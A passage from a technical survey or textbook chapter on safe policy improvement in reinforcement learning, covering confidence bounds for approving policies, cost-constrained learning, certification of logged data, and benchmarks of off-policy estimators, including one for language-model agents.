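Repeated testing can also raise the chance of approving a bad policy. Thomas and colleagues' incremental algorithm, Daedalus, repeatedly collects new runs, proposes a candidate policy and tests it. Their 2015 paper gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of at least one bad approval over *k* rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit to *k*δ. After 20 rounds with δ = 5%, the corrected limit is 100%, so there is no overall guarantee. If the tests were independent, the chance could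 be as high as 64%, but Thomas notes that they share training data and that nobody had shown whether the smaller figure applies.

Reusing test runs can also lead to overfitting. Suppose a candidate fails, and its designer looks at the results, adjusts the policy and tests it again on the same runs. After enough attempts, the policy fits chance features of those runs, which have in effect become training data. Daedalus avoids this by choosing candidates using only the training set and discarding the test set each time it approves a policy. But Thomas and colleagues recommend a second version that keeps all the runs, because larger test sets give much tighter bounds. They expect the resulting bias to be small compared with how conservative the concentration inequality is. This is a reasonable risk for a simulated car, but the formal guarantee no longer holds after the first change of policy.

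### Guarantees over a series of deployments

Some methods limit the total loss over a series of deployments instead of testing each policy against the baseline separately. The algorithm in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) adds up lower bounds on the values of all the policies it has run so far and of the next candidate. It runs the candidate only if the total is at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned over the same number of runs, where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the user is willing to lose. Otherwise it runs the baseline. If the baseline's value is unknown, the algorithm uses an upper bound on it. With high probability, the condition holds after every run, so the user doesn't have to add up a separate error probability for each test.

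However, this guarantee allows individual policies to be worse than the baseline. Suppose the cart's owner requires an average of 2.4 per run over two equally long deployments. If the first policy earns 3.0 per run, the second may earn as little as 1.8, which is less than a cart earns by always driving slowly. This is acceptable if only the total matters, as it may for advertising revenue, but it is a poor rule for a hospital, where good results for earlier patients do not compensate later ones.

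*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses such a margin to try items that the logging policy never recommended. For the first deployment, its algorithm trains on half the log and repeatedly uses the other half to compute a lower bound on the policy's value. The algorithm becomes more cautious when the bound is below a threshold and less cautious when it is above. In later deployments, any surplus from earlier ones relaxes the requirement. Because the second half of the log influences every step of training, it is no longer an independent test set, and the evidence for safety comes mainly from the experiments.

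One experiment used a set of labelled documents to create a recommendation problem in which a fifth of the possible labels were new. Two conventional methods fell below the threshold in all 30 runs with each of three logging policies. The new method with a single deployment never fell below it, but even with the best logging policy it chose new labels only 1.1% of the time. Spreading the learning over five deployments raised that share to 2.4%, but 2 of the 30 runs then fell below the threshold. A method with no failures in 30 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%, so experiments of this size cannot confirm that a method's error rate is below 5%.

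## Policies with cost limits: testing the reward and the costs together

A pre-deployment test for a constrained policy must check that the candidate earns more reward than the baseline and that its costs stay within their limits. The cost check is often harder to pass, because training tends to push the costs up to those limits.

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

With *m* separately recorded costs and limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$, the learner has to solve

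$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,m .$$

A Markov decision process with such limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*. The usual way to solve one is to attach a price $\lambda_i\ge0$ to each limit and charge the policy for any excess. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

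The learner picks the policy that maximizes *L*, while an opponent picks the multipliers $\lambda_i$ that minimize it. If the policy exceeds a cost limit, the opponent can raise that limit's multiplier indefinitely, so the learner has to comply. If the policy is below a limit, the opponent's best choice for that multiplier is zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) note in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that for fixed multipliers, the learner has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$, so standard methods can solve it.

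For the two-move cart with a limit of 0.12 collisions per run,

$$L=2(1+p)-\lambda(0.2p-0.12)=2+0.12\lambda+(2-0.2\lambda)p .$$

If the penalty per collision is below 10, the learner always drives fast, and if it is above 10, the learner always drives slowly. At exactly 10, every *p* gives *L* = 3.2. The limit therefore implies an exchange rate of 10 units of reward per collision, which the owner did not have to choose. The best policy within the limit is *p* = 0.6, with a value of 3.2 and a cost value of exactly 0.12.

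With the right penalty per collision, though, training doesn't push the learner towards 0.6. Many algorithms return only deterministic policies, which here means always slow or always fast. The solution is then a mixture, in which the cart draws a policy at random before each run, always fast with probability 0.6 and always slow with probability 0.4. This earns 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 and causes 0.12 collisions on average, the same as *p* = 0.6.

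### Why the policy needs both tests

If a policy is exactly on its cost limit, a small error in the estimates can put it over. If a fast move really had an 11% chance of a collision instead of 10%, the cost value at *p* = 0.6 would be 0.132, which is above the limit. A gate that requires the 95% upper bound on the cost to be within the limit would pass such a policy only about 5% of the time, however large the log.

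Training also tends to produce errors in the dangerous direction, because a learner maximising the Lagrangian favours actions whose reward it overestimates and whose cost it underestimates (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*). Their algorithm counters this by predicting whole distributions of reward and cost, then discarding the highest predictions for reward and the lowest for cost.

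A policy's training target is not evidence of its cost, because the policy may not meet the target. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested the constrained decision transformer, a method that takes a target cost as an input. On a simulated task where a car drives to goals among hazards, with a cost budget of 25, the method's average cost was 38 when they set the target to 25 and 41 when they set it to 5.

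The opposite failure is a policy that meets its cost limit by doing nothing useful. An always-slow cart never collides, but it earns 2.0, less than the baseline's 2.4. Haroon and Fleming's results include similar cases. On a simulated four-legged robot, one constrained method reached a cost of zero with a reward of −3,000, while plain imitation of the log earned 2,876. On a simulated drone, their own method cut the cost from 36.5 to zero, against a budget of 10, but the reward fell from 383 to 42. They report that nothing in their procedure detects this kind of collapse. Testing the reward against the baseline would detect it.

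### Upper bounds on the cart's collisions

The gate therefore compares a lower bound on the reward with the baseline's value, and an upper bound on each cost value with its limit. The owner's candidate, *p* = 0.5, has a true cost value of 0.10, below the limit of 0.12. The table gives the 95% upper bound on this cost value when the estimate equals the true value.

| Method | Bound from 1,000 runs | Bound from 5,000 runs |
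|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory weights | 0.133 | 0.115 |
| Per-decision weights | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, if the state is complete | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Running the candidate itself | 0.116 | 0.107 |

With 1,000 recorded runs, all three off-policy methods lead the owner to refuse an acceptable policy. With whole-trajectory weights, the lower bound on reward from these runs is 2.75, well above 2.4, so the policy fails only the cost test. With 5,000 runs, it passes both tests.

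Estimates from a finite log vary around the true value. With whole-trajectory weights, the candidate passes the cost test on roughly 30% of logs with 1,000 runs and 70% of logs with 5,000, and reaches 90% at about 9,000 runs. The test needs this much data because collisions are rare in the log. In a log of 1,000 runs, half of the cost estimate comes from the eight or so runs that had two fast moves and a collision.

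The owner could instead choose a policy with more room below the limit. With 1,000 runs, *p* = 0.45 has an upper bound of 0.118 and would pass, with a value of 2.9. With 5,000 runs, the highest setting that would pass is about 0.52, with a value of 3.04. An owner who knew the collision rate exactly could use 0.6, with a value of 3.2.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, build this margin into learning. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the learner may return a policy that exceeds the limit *d* by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it may not exceed the limit at all, so the algorithm trains against a tighter limit, *d* − Δ, to absorb its estimation errors. For *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, the numbers of runs needed to come within ε of the best reward are of the order

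$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)},$$

where ζ, the *Slater constant*, is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. For the cart, ζ is 0.12, because driving slowly causes no collisions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, strict feasibility multiplies the number of runs by $H^2/\zeta^2$, or about 280. These counts are for a learner that runs its own trial policies, so they do not say how large a log a gate needs, but the reason for the extra cost is the same: the tighter the limit, the smaller the errors the learner can afford.

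### Sharing the error probability

A constrained policy faces at least two tests, and each can give a wrong result. As with several candidates, giving each of *k* tests δ/*k* keeps the total error probability within δ. With two tests at 2.5% each, the cart's upper bound on cost from 5,000 runs rises from 0.115 to 0.118, and the candidate still passes. With five cost limits and a reward test, each test gets 0.83%, and the bound on collisions rises to 0.122. The candidate then fails the collision test because the owner added limits on other costs.

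The two tests need not get equal shares of the error probability. The cart passes its reward test by a wide margin, so the owner could give that test 1% and leave 4% for collisions. The bounds would then be 2.84 for reward and 0.116 for collisions. The owner must fix the shares before seeing the results, since otherwise they could shift error probability to whichever test was about to fail.

For a single candidate fixed in advance, dividing δ is often stricter than necessary. An unacceptable policy violates at least one requirement, so if approval requires passing every test, the policy can be approved only if the test of that requirement wrongly passes it. If each test has at most a 5% chance of making this error, the chance of approving an unacceptable policy is also at most 5%, however many requirements there are. The owner does need to divide δ if all the bounds must hold at once, for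 example in a report to a regulator, or if they test several candidates.

Adding tests increases the chance of rejecting an acceptable policy. If such a policy has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53% chance of passing all six.

### Learning under limits from a fixed log

Le and colleagues turned the contest between learner and opponent into an algorithm that needs only a log. The log must record every cost. The algorithm treats the main objective as another cost to minimise and caps the sum of the prices at a number *B*. It works in rounds:

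1. Set equal starting prices, with a share of *B* held by a dummy limit that no policy can break.
2. Learn the best policy for the current prices from the log with fitted Q iteration, the counterpart of fitted Q evaluation that assumes the best next action.
3. Estimate that policy's main cost and each limited cost with fitted Q evaluation on the same log.
4. Form a mixture that picks one of the policies learned so far at random and follows it for the whole run. Its estimated costs are the averages of theirs.
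5. Average the prices used so far, learn the best policy for those averages, and estimate its costs too.
6. Calculate how much the opponent could still gain by changing prices against the mixture, and how much the learner could still gain by changing policy against the average prices. If the total is at most a tolerance ω, return the mixture.
7. Otherwise, raise the prices of limits that the latest policy breaks, lower the others, rescale the total to *B*, and start another round.

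With one limit and *B* = 30, the cart's penalty weight starts at 15. At that weight, the learner always drives slowly, which keeps the cost 0.12 below the limit, so the weight falls. Once it drops below 10, the learner switches to always driving fast, which puts the cost 0.08 above the limit, and the weight rises again. The two effects balance when 60% of the policies are fast, and the mixture then has a cost value of 0.12, equal to the limit.

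The guarantee leaves some slack. In the proof, Le and colleagues first show that the mixture's estimated cost exceeds a limit by at most

$$\frac{2(\bar C+\omega)}{B},$$

where $\bar C$ bounds the main cost, and they then add the error of fitted Q evaluation. A higher cap on prices reduces the slack but calls for more data and more rounds. The main theorem has $\bar C+B\bar G$ in place of $\bar C$, where $\bar G$ is the largest one-step value of a limited cost. Read literally, that version could never guarantee a slack below $2\bar G$, so the proof's version is the informative one.

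### The FrozenLake and CarRacing experiments

FrozenLake is a simulated 8 × 8 grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Le and colleagues recorded 5,000 trajectories and set a limit of 0.1 on the chance of falling into a hole, about three-quarters of the logging policy's rate. When they ran the learned policy mixtures in the simulator, the mixtures always met the limit and reached the goal nearly as often as an agent trained in the simulator without any limit.

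This is an easy test of a cost limit because falling into a hole ends the run before the agent reaches the goal, so avoiding holes and reaching the goal mostly require the same behaviour. It is also unclear how well the log covered the grid. The main text describes the logging policy as a shortest-path policy with some random moves added, but according to the appendix it moved at random 95% of the time.

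The evidence that the policies met the limit comes from running them, and the formal guarantee adds little. With the experiment's *B* of 30 and a main cost of at most 1, the slack is at least 0.067, so even with no evaluation error, the policy could fall into a hole 16.7% of the time. For a table with one entry for each of the 256 combinations of square and move, the theorem's explicit formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ recorded steps to reduce ε to 0.1.

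CarRacing is a harder test. The agent sees only images of a simulated track and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The log had about 1,500 trajectories totalling 94,000 steps. Le and colleagues limited the number of braking actions and the distance from the centre of the lane, each to about 75% of the level for an agent trained without limits. These limits conflict with speed, since a fast driver cuts corners and brakes often. The first few mixtures broke the braking limit, but the final one met both limits and was about as fast as the unconstrained agent.

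In a grid search over penalty weights fixed in advance, only about 10% of the resulting policies met both cost limits, and small changes in the weights could make a large difference to the costs. Adjusting the weights in response to estimated costs was clearly better than fixing them in advance.

The experiment also compared ways of estimating a braking or lane-keeping cost from the log. Fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate than the alternatives on CarRacing, and about as good as the best of them on FrozenLake. Per-decision importance sampling typically gave an estimate of zero on CarRacing because hardly any recorded run matched the choices of the policy, which was deterministic, over as many as 469 steps. A gate that relied on this estimate would approve the policy. The doubly robust estimators performed poorly, partly because their learned model of the track could not predict more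 than a few steps ahead, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how they would perform with a good model.

### When the same data train and check the policy

Le and colleagues' algorithm uses one log to learn the policies, estimate their costs and determine when to stop. Suppose the cart's log has 200 fast first moves with 14 collisions and 200 fast last moves with 20. The true collision rate is 10% for both, and a count of 14 or lower happens by chance about one time in eleven. Fast first moves look safer in this log, so the learned policy always drives fast on the first move and half the time on the last. Its estimated cost is 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12, which is exactly the limit. Its true cost is 0.15, and a second evaluation on the same log would repeat the error.

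The estimates inside the algorithm are useful for adjusting the penalty weights on the costs, but they should not also be used as the final test. If the owner of a log with 5,000 runs learns the policy from 1,000 and tests it on the other 4,000, the test is independent and the upper bound for *p* = 0.5 rises only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.117.

Le and colleagues also suggest replacing the mixture with the single policy that has the best estimates. A single policy is simpler to run, but choosing it this way again favors policies whose estimates are too favorable by chance, so a gate should test the policy that will run.

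### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming keep their checking data separate, and they do not need a cost for every step. Instead, they assume someone can say which of two short clips looks safer and can occasionally judge whether a whole run went over its budget. A neural network learns to score states from the clip comparisons, and the method ranks all the runs in the log by their average scores. It then trains a policy to imitate the highest-ranked runs.

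To decide how many runs to select, the procedure draws 200 at random from the log and obtains a label for each showing whether it is over budget. The aim is a selection in which at most 25% of runs are over budget. The procedure starts with the top 15% of the ranking, then tests larger and larger selections and stops at the first that fails. About 30 of the 200 labeled runs fall in the top 15%, and that selection passes if no more than about four of them are over budget. If this first test fails, the procedure issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection, which it reports as uncertified.

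The guarantee is that

$$\Pr\big(\text{a certificate is issued and more than 25\% of the selection is over budget}\big)\le10\% .$$

Because the order is fixed and the procedure stops at the first failure, every test can use the full 10% chance of error. The procedure can certify wrongly only if the first selection in the sequence that is actually too unsafe passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Dividing the 10% among all twelve tests would also be valid, but on one task it would cut the chance of a certificate from 65% to 30%.

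The method produced policies with an average cost within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks. Imitating the whole log achieved this on two. Imitating only the runs that were truly within budget also achieved it on 12, but requires a label for every run. The labels came from the simulators' cost functions, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human judges.

The procedure issued certificates on only four tasks. One reason is that a run with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 counts as unsafe, even though imitating it does little harm. On other tasks, the ranking could not produce a clean enough selection, so refusing a certificate was correct. More labels help only in borderline cases. On one navigation task, 200 labels gave a 66% chance of a certificate, and 360 would raise it to 90%.

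A certificate deserves little trust if the procedure almost never issues one. For the four-legged robot, Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw of labels thousands of times, and the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of draws. All of those certificates were wrong, but the guarantee still held because it allows wrong certificates in up to 10% of draws.

They also used the 200 labels to train a classifier that selected the runs. This worked almost as well, with 11 of 15 tasks within budget, but it left no labels for checking the selections, so the procedure could not certify or reject them.

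### From safe data to a safe policy

Even a correct certificate covers only the training data. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the procedure had not certified the selected runs, but only 14.5% of them were over budget, well below the 25% target. The policy trained on them still had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. A policy trained only on runs that were truly within budget averaged 37. A policy trained by imitation copies imperfectly, and small mistakes can lead it into situations that the safe runs never reached.

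Whether a policy stays within budget also depends on the learning method. When Haroon and Fleming retrained the constrained decision transformer on certified selections from the four tasks, all 36 policies stayed within budget. When they relaxed the target from 25% to 40% unsafe runs, the transformer stayed within budget on 14 of 24 selections, and simple imitation did so on 22. The transformer is designed to reproduce high rewards, and in these logs the high-reward runs were often the ones that exceeded the budget.

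They therefore tested the finished policies directly, with 2,000 new simulated runs for each of five policies per task. Each policy was trained with a different *seed*, the number that sets the random choices in training. On ten of the 15 tasks, an upper bound on the average cost was within budget for all five policies. Two of the 12 tasks that had looked safe on average failed this test. On CarButton2, all five policies had average costs within the budget of 25, but the upper bound for the worst one was 26.1. This was an ordinary false refusal, which more runs would probably have reversed.

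On PointCircle1, by contrast, two of the five policies exceeded the budget of 25, with average costs of 59 and 28. The other three had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, which brought the average over all five down to 21, within the budget. Little about the training data would have exposed the two bad policies in advance. Across all tasks, the size of the selection, the fraction of the log it kept and its share of unsafe runs each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost between policies. A gate should therefore test the exact policy that will run, since an average over several training runs can describe a method well even when one of its policies is far over the limit.

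These tests required running the policies, which an owner with only a log may want to avoid. They also needed many runs, because the bound allows for costs between 0 and 1,000. With 100 runs, this range alone would add about 70 to the bound, so no policy could pass with a budget of 25, even if every observed cost were zero.

### Average cost and the chance of a violation

In FrozenLake, a run can have at most one fall, so the limit on average cost also limits the chance of falling. On tasks where costs accumulate, a policy can meet the limit on average and still exceed it in some runs. Haroon and Fleming's policies for PointGoal2 passed the average-cost test, with a mean of 18.5 and an upper bound of 24.0 against the budget of 25, but the upper bound on the chance that a single run exceeds 25 was 32%. Even policies trained only on runs within budget exceeded it in up to a quarter of runs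 across the 15 tasks.

The Lagrangian does not account for how costs vary between runs. Consider two policies for the 20-move cart. One chooses fast or slow with equal probability at each move. The other tosses a coin before the run and then drives fast or slowly throughout. Both earn 30 and cause one collision on average, so their Lagrangian values are equal whatever the multipliers. But the chance of more than two collisions in a run is 7.5% for the first and 16% for the second. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object to limits on averages because an optimal policy can combine rare catastrophes with needless caution the rest of the time.

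An alternative to limiting a policy's average cost is to penalize only the cost above the budget in each run. This method adds the running total of costs to the state so that the policy can become more careful as it uses up the budget. In a simulated driving task, a policy with an ordinary limit kept its average cost just under the budget, but individual runs often exceeded it, sometimes by more than a factor of two. Penalizing the excess brought the expected excess close to zero for a fairly small loss of reward.

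The same gate works for a limit on the chance of a violation if the cost is set to 1 when a run exceeds its budget and 0 otherwise. In live tests this chance is often easier to bound than an average cost, because each run's value is known to be either 0 or 1. If none of 100 runs exceeds the budget, the 90% upper bound on the chance of a violation is 2.3%, however large a single run's original cost could be.

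Estimating that chance from another policy's log is harder. Whether a run exceeds its budget depends on all its moves, so per-decision weights must include every move, and over long runs they have the full variance of whole-trajectory weights. Fitted Q evaluation can avoid those weights, but only if the analyst adds the running total of the cost to the state, and the regression must then learn more from the same data.

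## Experiments where the true value is known

Whether an estimate can be trusted depends on assumptions that an owner can rarely check from a log. In a simulator, researchers can measure the errors directly. They run a logging policy to create a log and give each estimator only that log. They then run the candidate policy thousands of times and compare its average total reward with each estimate. For the two-move cart, 10,000 runs of the candidate would give its value to within about 0.014. Repeating the process with new logs shows how much the error varies between logs.

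Ordinary records do not allow this comparison because they lack the outcomes of actions that nobody took. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers test on synthetic data or on mixtures of real and simulated data. One of its tests takes the situations from real film-rating records and the rewards from a simulator trained on real users' ratings.

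### Scores for judging an estimator

*Absolute error* is the distance between the estimate and the true value. *Rank correlation* measures whether the estimates put a set of policies in the right order. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy *i*'s true rank and its estimated rank, and there are *n* policies without ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The rank correlation between estimated and true values is 1 when the estimates put the policies in the correct order, about 0 when the order is random and −1 when it is reversed. *Regret@k* is the true value of the best policy in the whole set minus the true value of the best policy among the *k* with the highest estimates. With *k* = 1, it is the expected reward lost by running the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

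The table shows these scores for Estimator A, the earlier method that adds 0.5 to every value, and Estimator B, a second imaginary method. A policy passes the gate if its estimate exceeds the baseline's 2.4.

| Policy | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| *p* = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| *p* = 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
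| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Regret@1** | | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Wrong gate decisions** | | 2 | 0 |

Estimator B gets the order wrong in two places, but only Estimator A makes mistakes at the gate. Absolute error is therefore the most relevant of the three scores for a gate, but it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates or account for how close a policy is to the threshold. A benchmark designed for gates would also count false acceptances and false refusals, which the two main benchmarks do not.

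### The Caltech benchmark

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs with runs of a few steps to Enduro, an Atari driving game with runs of 1,000 steps. The study used each candidate policy's average cumulative reward over 10,000 runs as its true value, and each experiment used ten random seeds.

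Four of the estimators used importance sampling, eight were direct methods such as fitted Q evaluation (FQE) and learned models, and 21 were hybrids related to the doubly robust estimator. The most successful hybrid, MAGIC, combines several estimates. Each one uses importance weights to correct the learned values up to a different step of the run, then relies on the learned values alone. Q(λ), also in the table, resembles FQE but uses rewards from several later steps in each regression target.

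No estimator was best everywhere. The last column shows how often each one came within 10% of the best performer.

| Estimator | Conditions that suited it | Near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | Badly wrong model or function class | 30.0% |
| FQE | Random environment, very different policies | 23.7% |
| State-visit weights | Long runs, similar policies | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | Badly wrong function class, ample computing power | 17.3% |
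| Q(λ) | Moderately different policies, ample computing power | 15.0% |
| Per-decision weights, normalised | Short runs, similar policies | 4.7% |

In the experiments, the difference between the policies affected accuracy more than the length of the run did, contrary to the common belief that length matters most. When the runs were short and the policies similar, lengthening the runs made the estimates 10 times less accurate, while increasing the difference between the policies by a comparable amount made them 100 times less accurate. The two changes were comparable in that the largest one-step weight, raised to the power of the number of steps, was the same in both cases.

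The cart shows how this can happen. A candidate with *p* = 0.3 over eight moves and one with *p* = 0.45 over four moves both have a largest possible trajectory weight of about 26. But the mean squared weight is 1.6 for the first and 3.7 for the second, which differs more from the logging policy. The same number of recorded runs therefore gives the second candidate less than half the effective sample size.

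The ranking also depended on model fit. In a version of the graph environment that hid part of the state, hybrids were much more accurate than direct methods, as the example of the cart's unrecorded brake heat suggests. Direct methods often did better when the environment was random and the log was small, or when the analyst had to estimate the logging policy's probabilities. Learned models did well in small environments with plenty of data, but were among the worst direct methods when the input was an image. On Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat the average of the recorded returns, which ignores the candidate policy.

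Voloshin and colleagues turned these findings into a decision tree for choosing an estimator. The choice depends on whether the function class fits, how much the policies differ and how random the environment is. They acknowledge that someone with only logged data often cannot tell whether the function class fits. They also assumed full overlap and tested only environments with a finite set of actions.

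### The deep off-policy evaluation benchmark

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, used simulated robots and mazes in which each action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints. They supplied 10 to 96 policies for each task and ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value. They did not supply the logging probabilities, so methods that use those probabilities had to estimate them.

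The benchmark has two collections, RL Unplugged and D4RL. The RL Unplugged logs were recorded throughout agents' training, which gives wide coverage, and the candidate policies learned from those same logs. The D4RL logs come from varied and sometimes narrow sources, including human demonstrations, and the candidates come from separate training runs. The methods' rank correlation was 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL. The higher correlation on RL Unplugged reflects better overlap between the logs and the candidates, but evaluating a policy on its own training log lacks the independence of a held-out test.

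On RL Unplugged, FQE and learned models beat methods based on importance weights on all three scores. On D4RL, one version of FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, no method had a good absolute error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

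The individual failures matter more for a gate than the averages. On some tasks, FQE severely overestimated the values of poor policies, so a gate could pass them. On others, a learned model gave similar values to all the policies, so a gate would probably pass all of them or none.

Fu and colleagues tuned one method's settings on an easy task using the true policy values, then kept those settings for the other tasks. True values aren't available for real logged data, and researchers have been studying how to tune without them in 2025 and 2026.

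### Choosing an evaluator without the true value

FQE and learned models have their own settings, such as the size of a neural network, and different settings can give very different estimates. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask how to tune an evaluator that is itself used to tune other methods. They propose a way to choose among several estimated value functions and a new kind of benchmark to test such choices.

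Earlier tests of this kind used FQE to produce the competing value functions, but FQE often diverged on policies from one common learning algorithm, and researchers could not control how inaccurate its value functions were. The new protocol instead runs the candidate policy in altered copies of the simulator and computes its action values in each. Researchers can therefore control how far each value function departs from the truth. They can also test methods that choose between learned models, which the older protocol did not allow.

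The selection rule, called LSTD-Tournament, scores each value function $Q_i$ by

$$\mathcal L(Q_i)=\max_k\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}Q_k(s_t,a_t)\Big(Q_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,Q_i(s_t',\pi)\Big)\right|,$$

where $Q_i(s',\pi)$ is the average over the candidate's choices in the next state. The lowest score wins. For the true action values, the expression in large brackets averages zero for every state and action, so its average remains zero after multiplication by any function $Q_k$. Wrong action values leave an imbalance, and the rule uses the competing value functions to look for it. Averaging before taking the absolute value avoids the bias that random next states add to a squared error.

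For a cart with one move, the true action values (1 for slow, 2 for fast) score zero, and alternative values of 1 and 1.5 score 0.2 on a typical log. If the log contained no fast moves, both would score zero, and the rule would be no help in choosing between them. The theoretical guarantee assumes one of the competing functions is correct, and weakens when the functions are nearly identical, as they may be after small changes in settings.

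*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method multiplies the Bellman errors by the differences between competing value functions, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference. The method's guarantee is relative to the best available function and holds even if none is correct. It was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and about as accurate on the 2021 benchmark. But the best available function can still be badly wrong, so winning a tournament is not enough to qualify an estimate for use in a gate.

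### Simulating the environment of a language-model agent

Liu and colleagues, whose work on language-model agents supplied the earlier web-shopping example, tested a learned simulator on four benchmarks. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions with a search tool. In ScienceWorld it does science tasks described in text, in ALFWorld it does household chores, also described in text, and in WebShop it uses an imitation online shop. The simulator is a *diffusion world model*, a neural network that generates a plausible next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

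An earlier diffusion method, *STITCH-OPE* (2025), generates states and actions together in short segments and joins the segments into trajectories. This does not suit a language model, which has to read a page before it can write its next action. The newer method therefore alternates between the agent and the simulator:

1. Draw a real starting observation from the log and compress it into 64 numbers.
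2. Translate those numbers into eight vectors that the agent's language model can read in place of text.
3. Let the agent write an action, and convert it into an allowed command with the same software that the real benchmark uses.
4. Generate the next observation, still in compressed form, from noise in 50 steps, given the history and the command.
5. Predict the reward and whether the run has ended. If it has not, return to step 2, up to a maximum of 30 moves.
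6. Average the results of 32 simulated runs, or 64 in one ALFWorld experiment.

At each noise-removal step, the method also steers the next observation in two ways. It strengthens the influence of the agent's latest action, and it favours observations after which the agent would assign high probability to its own later actions. The second kind of steering comes from a target distribution over whole trajectories,

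$$q(\tau)\propto p_\mu(\tau)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid h_t)^{\alpha},$$

where $h_t$ is the history and α sets the strength of the steering. The paper states that with a perfect model and α = 1, this is exactly the candidate's distribution. That is wrong in general, because the logging policy's action probabilities are still in $p_\mu$. For the cart, the candidate with *p* = 0.5 gives all four sequences of moves the same probability, so *q* is simply the logging policy's distribution, with a value of 2.4 instead of 3.0.

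The actual simulation avoids this error by letting the agent choose its own actions. But the steering still distorts the environment, since on a real website the next page does not depend on what the agent will do after reading it. The case for the steering therefore rests on the empirical result that, without it, the rank correlation on WebShop fell from +0.90 to +0.30.

### How well the world model ranked agents

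Liu and colleagues began each experiment with a publicly available agent that had not been used to train the simulator. They made five policies from it by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They then ran each policy 64 to 128 times in the real benchmark to estimate its true value. A sixth comparison pooled ten policies made from two HotpotQA agents.

The agents behaved very differently from the ones that produced the logs. Whole-trajectory weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the benchmark. In one case the doubly robust estimate reached 6 × 10²⁰, even though the score cannot exceed 1. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values over the six comparisons.

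| Method | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | +0.82 | +0.67 |
| Normalised importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The world model was clearly the best at ranking these policies. The second-placed method's score is weak evidence that it can rank policies, because Liu and colleagues attribute its positive correlations to ties between weights too small for the computer to store.

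The comparison is less fair to FQE. The language model did not give a full list of action probabilities, so the FQE baseline assumed that the agent would take the action with the highest estimated value. The baseline therefore used the Bellman optimality equation instead of the candidate policy's Bellman equation, and it never used the agent's actual choices. Its poor result does not show that a correctly specified FQE would fail on these tasks.

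Most of the comparisons are also easy, because they rank an agent against noisier versions of itself. A developer would more often need to compare two competent agents. With only five policies, the correlations are uncertain. For one ALFWorld agent, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to +1.00.

For the headline figures, the estimates were averaged over five random seeds before the policies were ranked. Correlations from single seeds ranged from −0.50 to +1.00 for the other ALFWorld agent and from −0.10 to +1.00 on WebShop. More simulated runs would reduce this variation without using the real environment. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Halving the compressed observation to 32 numbers changed the WebShop correlation from +0.90 to −1.00. The simulator's prediction errors on held-out data did not reliably indicate which version would give accurate values, so a developer without the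 true values might not notice that the estimates were wrong.

### Why the same estimates would fail a gate

For the ALFWorld agent with a correlation of +0.80, the average estimates and true success rates were as follows.

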